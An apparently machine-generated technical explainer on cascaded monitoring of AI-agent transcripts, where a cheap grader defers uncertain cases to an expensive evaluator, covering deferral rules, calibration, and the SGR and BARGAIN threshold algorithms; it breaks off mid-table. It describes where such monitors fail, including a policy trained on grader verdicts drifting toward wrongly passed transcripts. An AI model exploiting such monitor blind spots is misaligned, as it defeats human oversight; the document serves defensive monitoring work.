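# Cascaded monitoring: a cheap learned grader that defers uncertain cases to an expensive evaluator

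## What a deferring cheap grader is and what has to be bounded

Cascaded monitoring is used to grade an AI system's outputs when the trusted grader costs too much to run on all of them. A small model, the cheap grader, scores every input by predicting the verdict of the expensive evaluator, which may be another model, a procedure or a person. If the cheap grader is highly confident, its verdict stands. Otherwise, the input goes to the expensive evaluator. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade and the step of passing on an input deferral; learning theorists call that step abstention or rejection. The idea goes back to the character-reading machines of the 1950s. The main difficulty is that nobody sees how often the cheap grader is wrong on the inputs it doesn't defer.

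Suppose a company runs coding agents that produce a million transcripts a day, each recording an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. The expensive evaluator is a frontier model that reads a transcript and returns "pass" or "flag". The company has saved the evaluator's past verdicts and trained a small model to predict them. The daily figure is illustrative but plausible, since OpenAI says it monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months, according to IT Brief Australia.

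*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed and cost of two judges of this kind. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments. JEV, a hosted model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, cost 4.4 cents for the same number. A million judgments would cost roughly $12,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $44 with JEV. JEV's price per token implies inputs of about a thousand tokens. Agent transcripts can be many times longer, so the evaluator's actual daily bill would be much higher.

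### Coverage and disagreement

The cheap grader gives an input x the verdict f(x) with confidence κ(x), which is usually the largest probability it assigns to any verdict. The evaluator's verdict is e(x). Inputs with κ(x) ≥ θ, where θ is the deferral threshold, are called accepted inputs, and the rest go to the evaluator. The definitions below are standard in work on classifiers that may decline to answer. They follow *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), except that the evaluator's verdict replaces the true label.

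- Coverage is the share of inputs that the grader accepts, P(κ(x) ≥ θ).
- Selective disagreement is the share of accepted inputs on which the two verdicts differ, P(f(x) ≠ e(x) | κ(x) ≥ θ).
- Overall disagreement is the share of all inputs that the grader both accepts and grades differently from the evaluator. It equals coverage times selective disagreement.

With 80% coverage and 2% selective disagreement, overall disagreement is 0.8 × 0.02 = 1.6%. Out of a million transcripts, the cheap grader decides 800,000 and defers 200,000 to the evaluator. In 16,000 of the 800,000, its verdict differs from the one the evaluator would have given.

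Either rate can mislead on its own. A grader with 5% coverage and 20% selective disagreement has an overall disagreement of 1%, which looks better than 1.6% even though one in five of its own verdicts is wrong. A grader may also achieve low selective disagreement only by deferring most of the traffic. Li and colleagues' cascade escalated 25% of pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of ordinary preference judgments, and 65% on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. On two further correctness workloads, it escalated 74% and saved only a quarter of the evaluator's fee.

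Rare flags are a bigger problem, because a plain disagreement rate counts a missed flag the same as a false alarm. If the evaluator would flag 1,000 of the million transcripts, 16,000 disagreements could include the cheap grader missing every one of them. A grader that passed every transcript without deferring would disagree with the evaluator on only 0.1% of them. One remedy is to weight the mistakes differently. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk with a general loss, which can give a missed flag a hundred times the weight of a false alarm. Another remedy is to bound missed flags separately.

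### When to defer

Chow (1957) treated the reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings, and he worked out the general trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). To derive his rule, suppose that every wrong verdict that stands carries a penalty of 1, that every deferral carries a penalty of c, and, for now, that the evaluator's verdict is correct by definition. Let r be the probability that the grader's verdict is wrong, among inputs with a given score. Accepting the grader's verdict on such an input then carries an average penalty of r, and deferring carries a penalty of c. The total penalty is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, so choosing the action with the lower average penalty on each input also gives the lowest average total. The rule is therefore to defer when r exceeds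 c, accept when r is below c, and do either when they are equal.

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and let p be the probability that the evaluator would flag the transcript. When c is 0.2, the grader flags if p is above 0.8, passes if p is below 0.2, and defers in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters, so for this c it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Once c reaches 0.5, the rule never requires a deferral, because the more likely verdict is wrong at most half the time.

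The cost ratio c is hard to set. If a deferral costs 1.2 cents and a wrong verdict does a dollar of harm, c is 0.012, and the grader may keep any input on which its chance of error is below about one in 83. If the harm is a hundred dollars, that becomes one in about 8,300. Few companies could say which figure is right for a missed transcript. Geifman and El-Yaniv raise the same difficulty about pricing the disengagement of an autopilot. An operator can avoid specifying the cost by maximising coverage under a cap on selective risk, or by minimising selective risk at a required coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks inputs by their probability of error and defers those above a threshold, with a random choice at the boundary if needed. An operator can therefore start from a cost, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage, whichever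 is easiest to justify.

### Calibration

Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost, so it works only if the grader's score is an actual probability. A grader is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the observed frequency at every value. For example, the evaluator should agree on 97% of all inputs with confidence 0.97. If c = 0.05 and the grader reports 0.97 on transcripts where the evaluator agrees on only 85%, the rule accepts them at an average cost of 0.15 each, when deferring would have cost 0.05. Language models usually err in this direction, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes LLM judges as systematically overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed for older classifiers that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

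A weaker property is enough if the operator has labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that the confidence score rank inputs sensibly. The operator sends a sample of inputs to the evaluator, sorts them by the grader's confidence, and counts the disagreements between grader and evaluator above each candidate threshold. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this procedure as long as their order stays the same. A poor ranking mostly reduces coverage, because the operator has to set a higher threshold to get few enough disagreements. The count comes from a finite sample, so it needs a margin for sampling error.

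A model's calibration and how well its confidence ranks its verdicts can both change with the material it judges. Li and colleagues measured how well JEV's confidence separated its errors from its correct verdicts, using the probability that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It was 0.84 on pairs of answers written in matching styles and 0.76 where the wrong answer was written more elaborately. On free prose with no reference text, every language-model judge they tested was near chance and still confident. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a calibration fitted on one task carries over to another, and classes the failure to carry over as one that can arise without optimisation pressure against the judge. For example, a threshold fitted on last quarter's coding transcripts may be wrong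 for this quarter's database work even if nobody is trying to deceive the grader.

### Agreement is not truth

Everything so far measures the cheap grader against the evaluator. What the company presumably cares about is whether a transcript really contains misconduct. Call the true answer y and the cascade's final verdict v. If v differs from y, then either v differs from e or e differs from y, and so

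P(v ≠ y) ≤ P(v ≠ e) + P(e ≠ y).

The cascade's error rate against the truth is at most its overall rate of disagreement with the evaluator plus the evaluator's own error rate. With 1.6% overall disagreement and an evaluator that errs on 5% of transcripts, the cascade errs on at most 6.6%. Rearranging the same argument gives a minimum of 3.4%, which the cascade reaches only if every disagreement corrects a mistake by the evaluator. Bounding the error on accepted inputs alone requires the evaluator's error rate on those inputs, which may differ a lot from its average over all traffic. The disagreement rate also misses mistakes that the grader and the evaluator share. A grader trained on the evaluator's verdicts also learns the evaluator's systematic mistakes, and each one it repeats counts as agreement.

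The choice of reference can reverse a result. Li and colleagues report that on 1,610 held-out pairs their cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. The cascade could beat GPT-6 because both were scored against benchmark labels. If GPT-6's verdicts had been the reference, GPT-6 would have scored 100% by construction, and every correction by JEV would have counted as an error. Such corrections were rare on the hard material. Human adjudicators who did not know which judge had given which verdict reviewed 69 disputed JudgeBench items and sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one.

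### A floor set by the evaluator's noise

Another problem with taking the evaluator as the reference is that it may give different verdicts on the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four language-model judges ten times each on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the sampling temperature at zero, settings that many people expect to make the output repeatable. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs on the same item gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on one benchmark and 5.3% on another. Across judges and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found on a small set of questions that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut one judge's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

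No imitator can predict this noise. The best it can do on a given input is return the evaluator's most common verdict, and it will still disagree with a new run whenever that run gives a different verdict. The rate of these disagreements is the imitator's floor. It lies between half the flip rate (the probability that two independent runs of the evaluator differ) and the full flip rate, however many verdicts are possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate is 4.9%, so a perfect imitator would still disagree with a single run on between 2.5% and 4.9% of items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) provides a more direct estimate by reporting how often a judge's majority verdict matches its individual runs. On the benchmark MT-Bench, they matched 98.9% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 97.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.5% for GPT-5.4, which puts the floor at about 1.1%, 2.1% and 3.5%.

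A judge's consistency is no evidence that its verdicts are right, either. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-consistency in the same comparison, 99.5%, yet it changed its verdict on 18.9% of items when the two answers swapped places. A grader trained to imitate that judge could match it almost perfectly and reproduce all of its position bias.

Deferral can lower the disagreement floor on accepted inputs because the evaluator's noise is concentrated on certain inputs. Ayyagari found that on items where the main judge's ten runs were not unanimous, about 40% of run pairs disagreed. A grader that is less confident on such items will defer them, and can then reach 2% selective disagreement even if 2% over all inputs is not achievable. But these deferrals don't necessarily improve accuracy. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*,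 showed that when the second model is also fallible, the best rule is to defer when its chance of being correct exceeds the first model's by more than the deferral cost c. If the evaluator is correct by definition, this reduces to Chow's rule. If correctness is measured against the truth and the evaluator's verdict is close to random, deferring incurs c and improves nothing. Disagreement on deferred inputs still falls to zero, because the evaluator's latest run becomes the official answer. Using the majority verdict over several runs as the reference would lower the floor, but would cost several times as much.

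### Where the inputs come from

The operator sets the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of inputs that the evaluator has labeled. A rate measured on this set can be used to estimate the rate on future inputs only if we assume something about how the two are related. The usual assumption, which Geifman and El-Yaniv also make, is that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. This means that each kind of transcript is as likely to appear in use as during calibration, and that no transcript's content affects which transcript comes next. The calibration set is then a fair sample of future inputs.

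An agent that learns from the verdicts breaks both conditions. Suppose one kind of transcript makes up 0.1% of the calibration set, and the cheap grader confidently passes it where the evaluator would flag it. This adds 0.1 percentage points to overall disagreement, which any sensible threshold would tolerate. Now suppose the verdicts are used as reward to train the policy, the model whose outputs the cascade grades. Training makes rewarded outputs more common, including these wrongly passed transcripts. If their share grows to 10%, they add ten percentage points to overall disagreement, even though the grader, evaluator and threshold have not changed. The original bound was correct for the old distribution, but the traffic no longer follows that distribution. This can happen without the policy intending to deceive or knowing that a cheap grader exists.

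A percentage bound on a cascade is therefore hard to interpret until its owner states what is bounded, against which reference, and under which assumption. "At most 2%" could refer to accepted inputs, all inputs, or missed flags. The reference could be one run of the evaluator, a majority of its runs, or the truth. The bound could assume a fixed stream of independent transcripts, or it could rest on an assumption that still holds when the policy adapts to the grader.

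## Setting the threshold from a labelled sample: the Selective Guaranteed Risk algorithm

Once the evaluator has labelled a calibration set, the operator still has to infer from the number of disagreements how often the grader will disagree with the evaluator on future transcripts. Suppose the grader agreed with the evaluator on all of 100 accepted examples. Its true selective disagreement could still be 2%, because a grader with that rate has a 13% chance of producing no disagreements in 100 examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper accounts for this uncertainty with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). SGR takes a trained grader, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target for selective disagreement and a failure probability δ. It returns a deferral threshold and an upper bound on selective disagreement for examples scoring above that threshold.

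### From a count to a bound

Suppose the operator fixes one threshold before looking at any labels. Of the calibration examples, n have enough confidence to be accepted, and the grader disagrees with the evaluator on k of those. If the examples are independent draws from the traffic, each accepted example has the same unknown probability R of being a disagreement, and R is the selective disagreement. The chance of seeing k or fewer disagreements is a binomial sum that falls as R rises. The bound b is the value of R at which this chance has fallen to δ:

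Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j} = δ

A computer solves the equation for b. If R were above b, the probability of a count of k or lower would be below δ. An operator who always reports b as the upper bound will therefore find that R exceeds it for at most a share δ of random calibration sets. The 95% in "95% confidence" refers to the random draw of the calibration set, not to any single transcript.

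When the sample contains no disagreements, the sum has one term, so the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ and the required sample size is n = ln δ / ln(1 − b). For a 1% bound with 95% confidence, that is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the operator needs 299 accepted examples. A 0.1% bound requires 2,995. At 95% confidence, the required number is about three divided by the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how small the observed rate is, would require 14,979 examples for the same 1% bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the binomial equation gives the tightest bound in this setting and that such inequalities only approximate it.

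Each disagreement in the sample raises the number of accepted examples needed. A 1% bound requires 473 accepted examples with one disagreement and 628 with two. A grader whose true disagreement rate is close to the target needs far more. Twenty disagreements in 1,000 accepted examples give a bound of about 2.9%, and 200 in 10,000 give about 2.25%, although the observed rate is 2% in both cases.

These numbers count only accepted examples. At 80% coverage, the operator must draw about 374 inputs to get 299 accepted ones. With a fixed threshold, the operator can run the cheap grader first and pay for labels only on the inputs it accepts. Li and colleagues measured a cost of $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 299 labels cost under $4 and 2,995 cost about $36. If the evaluator is a person who takes ten minutes per transcript, 299 labels take about 50 hours.

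Bounding the rate of missed flags takes many more evaluator calls. Suppose again that the evaluator would flag one transcript in a thousand, and that the company wants to show that the cheap grader passes at most 1% of those. The company needs a sample of 299 transcripts that the evaluator flagged, and the grader must have flagged or deferred every one. Finding 299 by random sampling takes about 299,000 evaluator calls. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work.

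### The search over thresholds

An operator rarely knows a good threshold in advance. SGR looks for one by bisection:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by the grader's confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle example as the candidate threshold, and count the accepted examples and the disagreements among them.
3. Compute the bound b from those two counts, using δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If b is below the target, move to a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise move to a higher one. Halve the remaining range and repeat, ⌈log₂ m⌉ times in all.

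For example, with 5,000 labelled transcripts, a 2% target and δ = 0.05, the search has 13 steps, so each step uses a failure probability of 0.05/13, or 0.0038. The first candidate threshold accepts the 2,500 most confident examples. If 20 of them are disagreements, the bound is about 1.4%, which is under the target, so the search lowers the threshold to accept 3,750. If 70 of those are disagreements, the observed rate of 1.9% is under the target, but the bound is about 2.5%, so the search raises the threshold again.

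SGR has to divide δ because searching over thresholds can select one that looks good by chance. A grader with a true disagreement rate of 1% has a 5% chance of producing no disagreements in 299 accepted examples. If an operator tested ten such thresholds on ten separate samples and kept any that passed, the chance of at least one undeserved pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In SGR the samples overlap, so the failures aren't independent. But by the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, even if the events are dependent. If each of ten tests fails with probability at most 0.005, the chance that any fails is at most 0.05.

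The number of extra labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds tested. With ten thresholds fixed in advance, establishing the 1% bound with no disagreements takes 528 accepted examples, compared with 299 for one threshold. A thousand thresholds would take 986.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch has a gap. It applies the binomial bound to each visited threshold as if that threshold had been fixed in advance, but the second threshold depends on the disagreement count at the first, and so on through the bisection. The search visits only 13 thresholds, but it could have ended at almost any of the 5,000 examples, so a strict union bound would have to cover all of them. That would raise the number of accepted examples needed for a 1% bound with no disagreements from 554 to 1,146. The practical error is probably small, because neighbouring thresholds share most of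 their examples. Still, a company that advertises a guarantee should close the gap, and it can do so easily by fixing a short list of thresholds in advance, or by choosing a threshold on half of the labels and testing it once on the other half, at the full δ.

Another way is to test the thresholds in a fixed order. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Jung and colleagues built for language-model judges in 2025, using the same binomial bound. The operator starts at the strictest threshold, works down a list, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. The procedure can only choose a threshold whose true error rate is too high if it passes the first such threshold on the list. That has probability at most δ, so δ doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. The Learn-then-Test framework covers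 such procedures in general. A single cluster of errors among the high-confidence examples can end the search, however. Starting at too strict a threshold also ends it, because a threshold with fewer than 299 accepted examples can't pass a test with a 1% target.

SGR as printed also returns the last threshold it tested, even if it missed the target. An operator should compare the returned bound with the target before using the threshold.

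### The results of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers, with true labels as the reference and δ = 0.001, so each error target was guaranteed with probability 99.9%. Their best-known result is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, where a classification counted as correct if the true category was among the network's top five predictions. With a 2% error target, the network classified 59.35% of the test images and erred on 1.89% of those. When only the top prediction counted, coverage at the same target fell to about 26%. On the ten-category benchmark CIFAR-10, coverage was 78.6% at a 1% target.

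The test error stayed below the stated bound in every reported experiment. This confirms the arithmetic more than the assumption that the calibration and test sets have the same distribution, because both sets came from a random split of one benchmark, which guarantees that the assumption holds.

The tables also show how far the observed error must fall below the certified limit to allow for sampling uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images, SGR needed a threshold with an observed error of 0.79% to certify an error of at most 1%. On ImageNet, with about 25,000 images, an observed error of 1.81% was enough to certify at most 2%.

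### Which confidence score to threshold

SGR's bound holds for any confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage. In the 2017 experiments, the largest output probability worked better than a score computed by rerunning the network with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers varied. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, counting only the network's top guess, the error was 10% with the largest probability and more than 20% with the variance score.

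Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared real scores with a perfect ranking. If a grader agrees with the evaluator on 95% of all inputs, a perfect ranking would let it accept 95% of them with no disagreement. Real scores fall short of this, partly because of ranking error, which order-preserving recalibration doesn't change. Temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, can change the order a little when there are many classes, but not when there are only "pass" and "flag", because it then stretches both probabilities in the same way on every input. In their image experiments, the largest reduction came from averaging five independently trained networks. Five graders at JEV's price would cost only about $220 per million judgments.

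Confidence scores from language-model judges have problems that those from image classifiers didn't. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the probability a judge gives its own answer saturates above 0.999 when the judge has to write its verdict in a structured format. On three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, those probabilities separated correct verdicts from errors worse than chance, scoring 0.32 to 0.49 where 0.5 is chance, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A score based on the consistency of the judge's written checks reached 0.56 to 0.70 on the same models. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human raters did not always rise with its confidence either, and they got a better ordering by training a small network to rank agreements above disagreements.

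The exact formula for the score has a fairly small effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) compared several scores computed from answer probabilities on multiple-choice science questions. Three were identical by construction, and a different one, the margin between options, gave almost the same coverage (84.1% against 84.9%). In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), entropy ranked errors best in 11 of 14 comparisons and margin in only one. But with two possible verdicts, entropy and margin rank cases identically if they are computed from the same probability. The entropy score there apparently used an average over several prompts and the margin score a single prompt, so the averaging probably explains the difference, which would agree with what Rabanser and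 Papernot found for ensembles.

The evidence on linear probes, which predict from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is correct, is mixed. In the multiple-choice study, a probe allowed only 5% coverage. On JudgeBench, the probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* nearly halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, from 0.145 with the judge's stated confidence to 0.077. On the easier RewardBench, they widened it from 0.045 to 0.067 because their confidence estimates were too low. But this gap measures calibration, and a well-calibrated score can still be poor at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes the two as separate tasks.

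A company can compare candidate scores on its own labels, and I would do that rather than pick one from the literature alone. The result may not hold on new data, though. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of when to escalate sentiment labels to a larger model, found that the preferred signal changed between development and test data. One of its candidate scores also came from the larger model's own explanation, so it can't help decide whether to call that model. Each combination of score and threshold also counts as a test. Comparing five scores at ten thresholds each makes 50 tests, and a 1% bound then requires 688 accepted examples with no disagreements. Scores should be compared on the same grader because, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) notes, the usual summary measure, the area under the curve of error against coverage, rewards a more accurate classifier even if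 its ranking is no better.

### Learning the deferral rule with the grader

SGR adds deferral to a grader that is already trained. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri instead train a classifier h and a separate rejection function r together, and accept an input when r(x) is positive. The penalties are the same as in Chow's rule, 1 for a wrong verdict that stands and c for a deferral. However, r can be any function in a chosen family, not only a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

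Their simplest example shows why this can matter. Suppose a grader reads a single number x from each transcript and flags those with x above θ, so that its confidence is the distance from θ. Suppose also that the evaluator's verdicts are predictable except where x is very low. The grader should defer those inputs, but its confidence is highest on them because they are furthest from θ. Any confidence threshold that defers them also defers everything else below θ. A separate rejection function can defer just the inputs with x below some lower value.

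Cortes and colleagues compared their method with a confidence-based one on seven small datasets. At c = 0.25, their method had a lower total loss on six, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On a dataset of skin-colour samples, it deferred 5% of inputs and erred on 3.0% of the rest, while the confidence-based method deferred 9% and erred on 13.5% of the rest. On a dataset about liver disorders, however, their method deferred 98% of inputs and still had a slightly higher loss.

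The advantage of joint training depends on these classifiers being simple. If the available classifiers include one that returns the evaluator's most likely verdict on every input, that classifier is the best choice on any set of accepted inputs, so training it first and adding deferral later loses nothing. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) calls the existence of such a classifier weak realizability. Joint training helps when the grader is too small to be right on every input, so that training has to favour some inputs over others. The grader in a cascade is small by design, so weak realizability may well fail for it.

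Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, applied the idea to neural networks. A shared network feeds three outputs: a prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction used only in training. For a target coverage t, the main loss is

selective risk + λ · max(0, t − coverage)²

The penalty is zero when coverage is at least t and grows quickly as coverage falls below t, which stops the network from lowering its risk by deferring nearly everything. The auxiliary output has to predict every training example. Without this output, the network would focus on an easy subset before it had learned useful features and overfit to that subset.

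At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error of 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network with a threshold on its largest probability. On 800,000 accepted transcripts, that difference would mean about 1,500 fewer disagreements. On a dataset of house numbers at 95% coverage, the two methods showed no measurable difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv attribute the gain to specialising the network for one coverage level, but their results only partly support this, because a network trained for 90% coverage and then adjusted to 80% had an error of 0.79%, no worse than the one trained for 80%.

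### Why joint training still needs fresh labels

The training set can't give a valid bound for a jointly trained rule, even though the rule has a threshold built in and the training data already have labels. The binomial argument holds only if the grader and its scores were fixed before the examples were drawn. A network that has memorised its training labels will show no disagreements on 299 of them, whatever its true disagreement rate. A learned rejection function can also make the bound invalid by learning to defer exactly those training examples that the grader gets wrong.

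In SelectiveNet's experiments, training data was misleading even for coverage, which is easier to estimate than disagreement. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set an ordinary network's threshold on the training set to accept 75% of inputs, it accepted only 64% of test inputs. SelectiveNet, trained for 75%, accepted 80%. They corrected the coverage by resetting the threshold on separate data. This requires only the grader's scores, not labels, and 5,000 fresh inputs are enough to determine coverage to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Limiting disagreement does require fresh labels, and for that they refer to their 2017 method.

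Cortes and colleagues prove a learning-theory bound that can be computed from training data and holds for every classifier and rejection function in their families at once. The bound is the training loss plus a measure of how well those families can fit random labels, plus a sampling term. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is 1.7 percentage points, which is too much for a 1% target. For a neural network that can memorise random labels, the random-label term makes the bound useless. The bound also limits the combined penalty for errors and deferrals, not selective disagreement.

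Retraining the grader produces a new f and new scores, so the old bound no longer applies. The company can test the new version on the same calibration set if nobody used those labels to train it or to decide what to change, and if δ covers all the versions. Retraining weekly for a year and testing ten thresholds each time makes 520 tests, so a 1% bound with no disagreements requires 921 accepted examples. If the developers use the calibration errors to fix the next version, the set has become training data and the company needs a new one.

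## Matching an expensive language model's verdicts: BARGAIN

SGR bounds errors on future inputs, so it has to assume that they resemble the calibration set. Companies that use language models to sort large document collections have one advantage, because they have every document before they start. They want the verdicts an expensive model would give, but will accept a few that differ to save money. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) formalized this task in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* and introduced an algorithm for it, BARGAIN.

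### A guarantee for one batch

A collection holds n records. The expensive evaluator, which database researchers call the oracle, would give record xᵢ the verdict e(xᵢ). The cheap grader, or proxy, gives each record a verdict and a confidence score. For every record, the algorithm returns an answer ŷᵢ, which is either the grader's verdict or the evaluator's. The user chooses an accuracy target T and a failure probability δ. The algorithm must then make as few evaluator calls as it can while ensuring that

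P(share of records with ŷᵢ = e(xᵢ) is at least T) ≥ 1 − δ

Deferred records receive the evaluator's own verdict, so only accepted records can disagree with it. A target of T limits disagreement across all records to 1 − T, so the grader must agree with the evaluator on at least 1 − (1 − T)/coverage of the accepted records. With a 98% target, that is 97.5% at 80% coverage, 90% at 20% coverage and 60% at 5% coverage. An operator who also wants the grader's own verdicts to be reliable can require at least T agreement among accepted records at every threshold, but more records will then be deferred.

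The probability in this guarantee comes from the algorithm's random choice of records to label. The records are fixed, so the guarantee requires no assumption about where they came from. Even if a policy trained against the learned grader wrote all of a day's million transcripts, the bound would still hold for that day, provided nobody changes the transcripts or the grader once sampling begins. But the company has to wait until the batch is complete before relying on any verdict, and it has to get new labels for the next day's batch.

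### SUPG and the normal approximation

Some earlier cascades set their thresholds from a labelled sample without allowing for sampling error. Zeighami and colleagues report that these cascades often had a precision below 65% when the user had asked for 90%. Precision is the share of the system's flags that the evaluator would also give. SUPG, published by Kang and colleagues in 2020, allows for sampling error. It accepts either a precision target or a recall target, where recall is the share of the evaluator's flags that the system finds.

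SUPG scores every record and then uses importance sampling to choose which ones to label. A record's chance of selection rises with the square root of its score, and some draws are uniform so that every record can be selected. High-scoring records are more likely to be flags, so this sample contains more flags than a uniform one. To undo the bias, SUPG weights each label by the inverse of its record's chance of selection.

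It then adds a margin for sampling error. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, adapted the method to accuracy targets. With m labels, their upper bound on disagreement is

average weighted error + z · s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted errors and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. The approximation becomes exact only as m grows without limit, so the guarantee is asymptotic and may fail at any sample size an operator can afford.

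The formula fails most easily when errors are rare, because s comes from the same sample as the average. A grader that disagrees with the evaluator on 2% of records has a 13% chance of showing no disagreements in 100 uniformly drawn labels. Both the average and s are then zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero. The bound therefore fails at least 13% of the time for this grader, when it should fail at most 5% of the time. For the same sample with no disagreements, the binomial bound would be about 3%.

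### How BARGAIN searches

BARGAIN combines the search for a threshold with the collection of labels:

1. Sort the records by confidence and take 20 candidate thresholds, so that the first accepts the top 5% of records, the second the top 10%, and so on.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, draw records at random from those above it and send them to the evaluator one at a time.
3. After each label, test whether the grader agrees with the evaluator often enough above this threshold. If the test passes, move to the next lower threshold and reuse the labels collected so far.
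4. If a threshold still hasn't passed after a reasonable number of labels, stop and return the previous one.

BARGAIN labels only records that score above the threshold it is testing, so it uses no labels on low-confidence records that it will defer anyway. SUPG's sampling doesn't take the target into account. Zeighami and colleagues illustrate the difference on a toy dataset with a 95% target and 50 labels for each method. SUPG took many of its labels from records scoring below 0.6 and chose a threshold of 0.9, which deferred almost everything, while BARGAIN found that 0.6 was safe.

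As in the fixed-order procedure that Jung and colleagues built for language-model judges, δ doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds.

Testing after every label creates a different problem. The binomial bound assumes a sample size chosen in advance, and an operator who checks repeatedly and stops at the first favourable count gets many chances to be lucky. BARGAIN instead uses a test that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas published in 2024, which stays valid however often the operator looks. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets, label by label, that the grader's agreement exceeds the required share q. After t labels the capital is

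K = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − q)) · (1 + λ₂(X₂ − q)) · … · (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − q))

where Xⱼ is 1 if the two verdicts agree on the j-th record and 0 if they don't. The stake λⱼ may depend only on earlier labels. If the true agreement is q or less, no bet has a positive expected profit, so the expected capital never rises above 1. The chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A threshold passes when the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

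This test needs fewer labels than Hoeffding's inequality because it adjusts its stakes to the labels' variance. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), whatever the labels are. With 50 labels and δ = 0.1, it is 15 percentage points, so even 50 agreements out of 50 can't establish 90% agreement. But when the grader nearly always agrees, the labels vary much less than that margin allows for. The variance of a single label is 0.25 when the grader agrees half the time and 0.0099 when it agrees 99% of the time. BARGAIN raises its stakes as the observed variance falls, up to a cap at which one disagreement loses three quarters of the capital. On a dataset of court opinions, 50 labels per threshold were enough for this test to confirm 90% agreement at every threshold above about 0.5, while Hoeffding's inequality confirmed it at none.

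The published formulas imply that the betting test needs 397 labels to establish 99% agreement with 95% confidence if the sample contains no disagreements, and 582 if it contains one. Each figure is about a hundred more than the binomial bound requires, because the betting test allows labeling to stop at any time. The extra labels cost little more than a dollar at GPT-6 Astra's price.

The rule for giving up on a threshold affects the cost but not the guarantee. BARGAIN first gathers a minimum number of labels (Zeighami and colleagues recommend 1% to 5% of the collection), then gives up on the threshold if the target is within one standard deviation of the observed agreement. Their pseudocode reverses the inequality in this explanation, so that line is worth checking before implementing the method.

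### The savings on eight datasets

Zeighami and colleagues compared the methods on eight yes-or-no tasks with a 90% accuracy target and δ = 0.1, averaging over 50 runs. In the first four tasks below, GPT-4o-mini was the cheap grader and GPT-4o the evaluator. The other four came from the SUPG experiments and used older neural networks. SUPG has no accuracy target, so the researchers adapted its precision method, tried ten label budgets and reported the best result. One version of BARGAIN sets a single threshold, and the other sets one for each verdict the grader can give.

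| Dataset | Records | Share of positives | Calls avoided, SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 855 | 23% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 36.7% |
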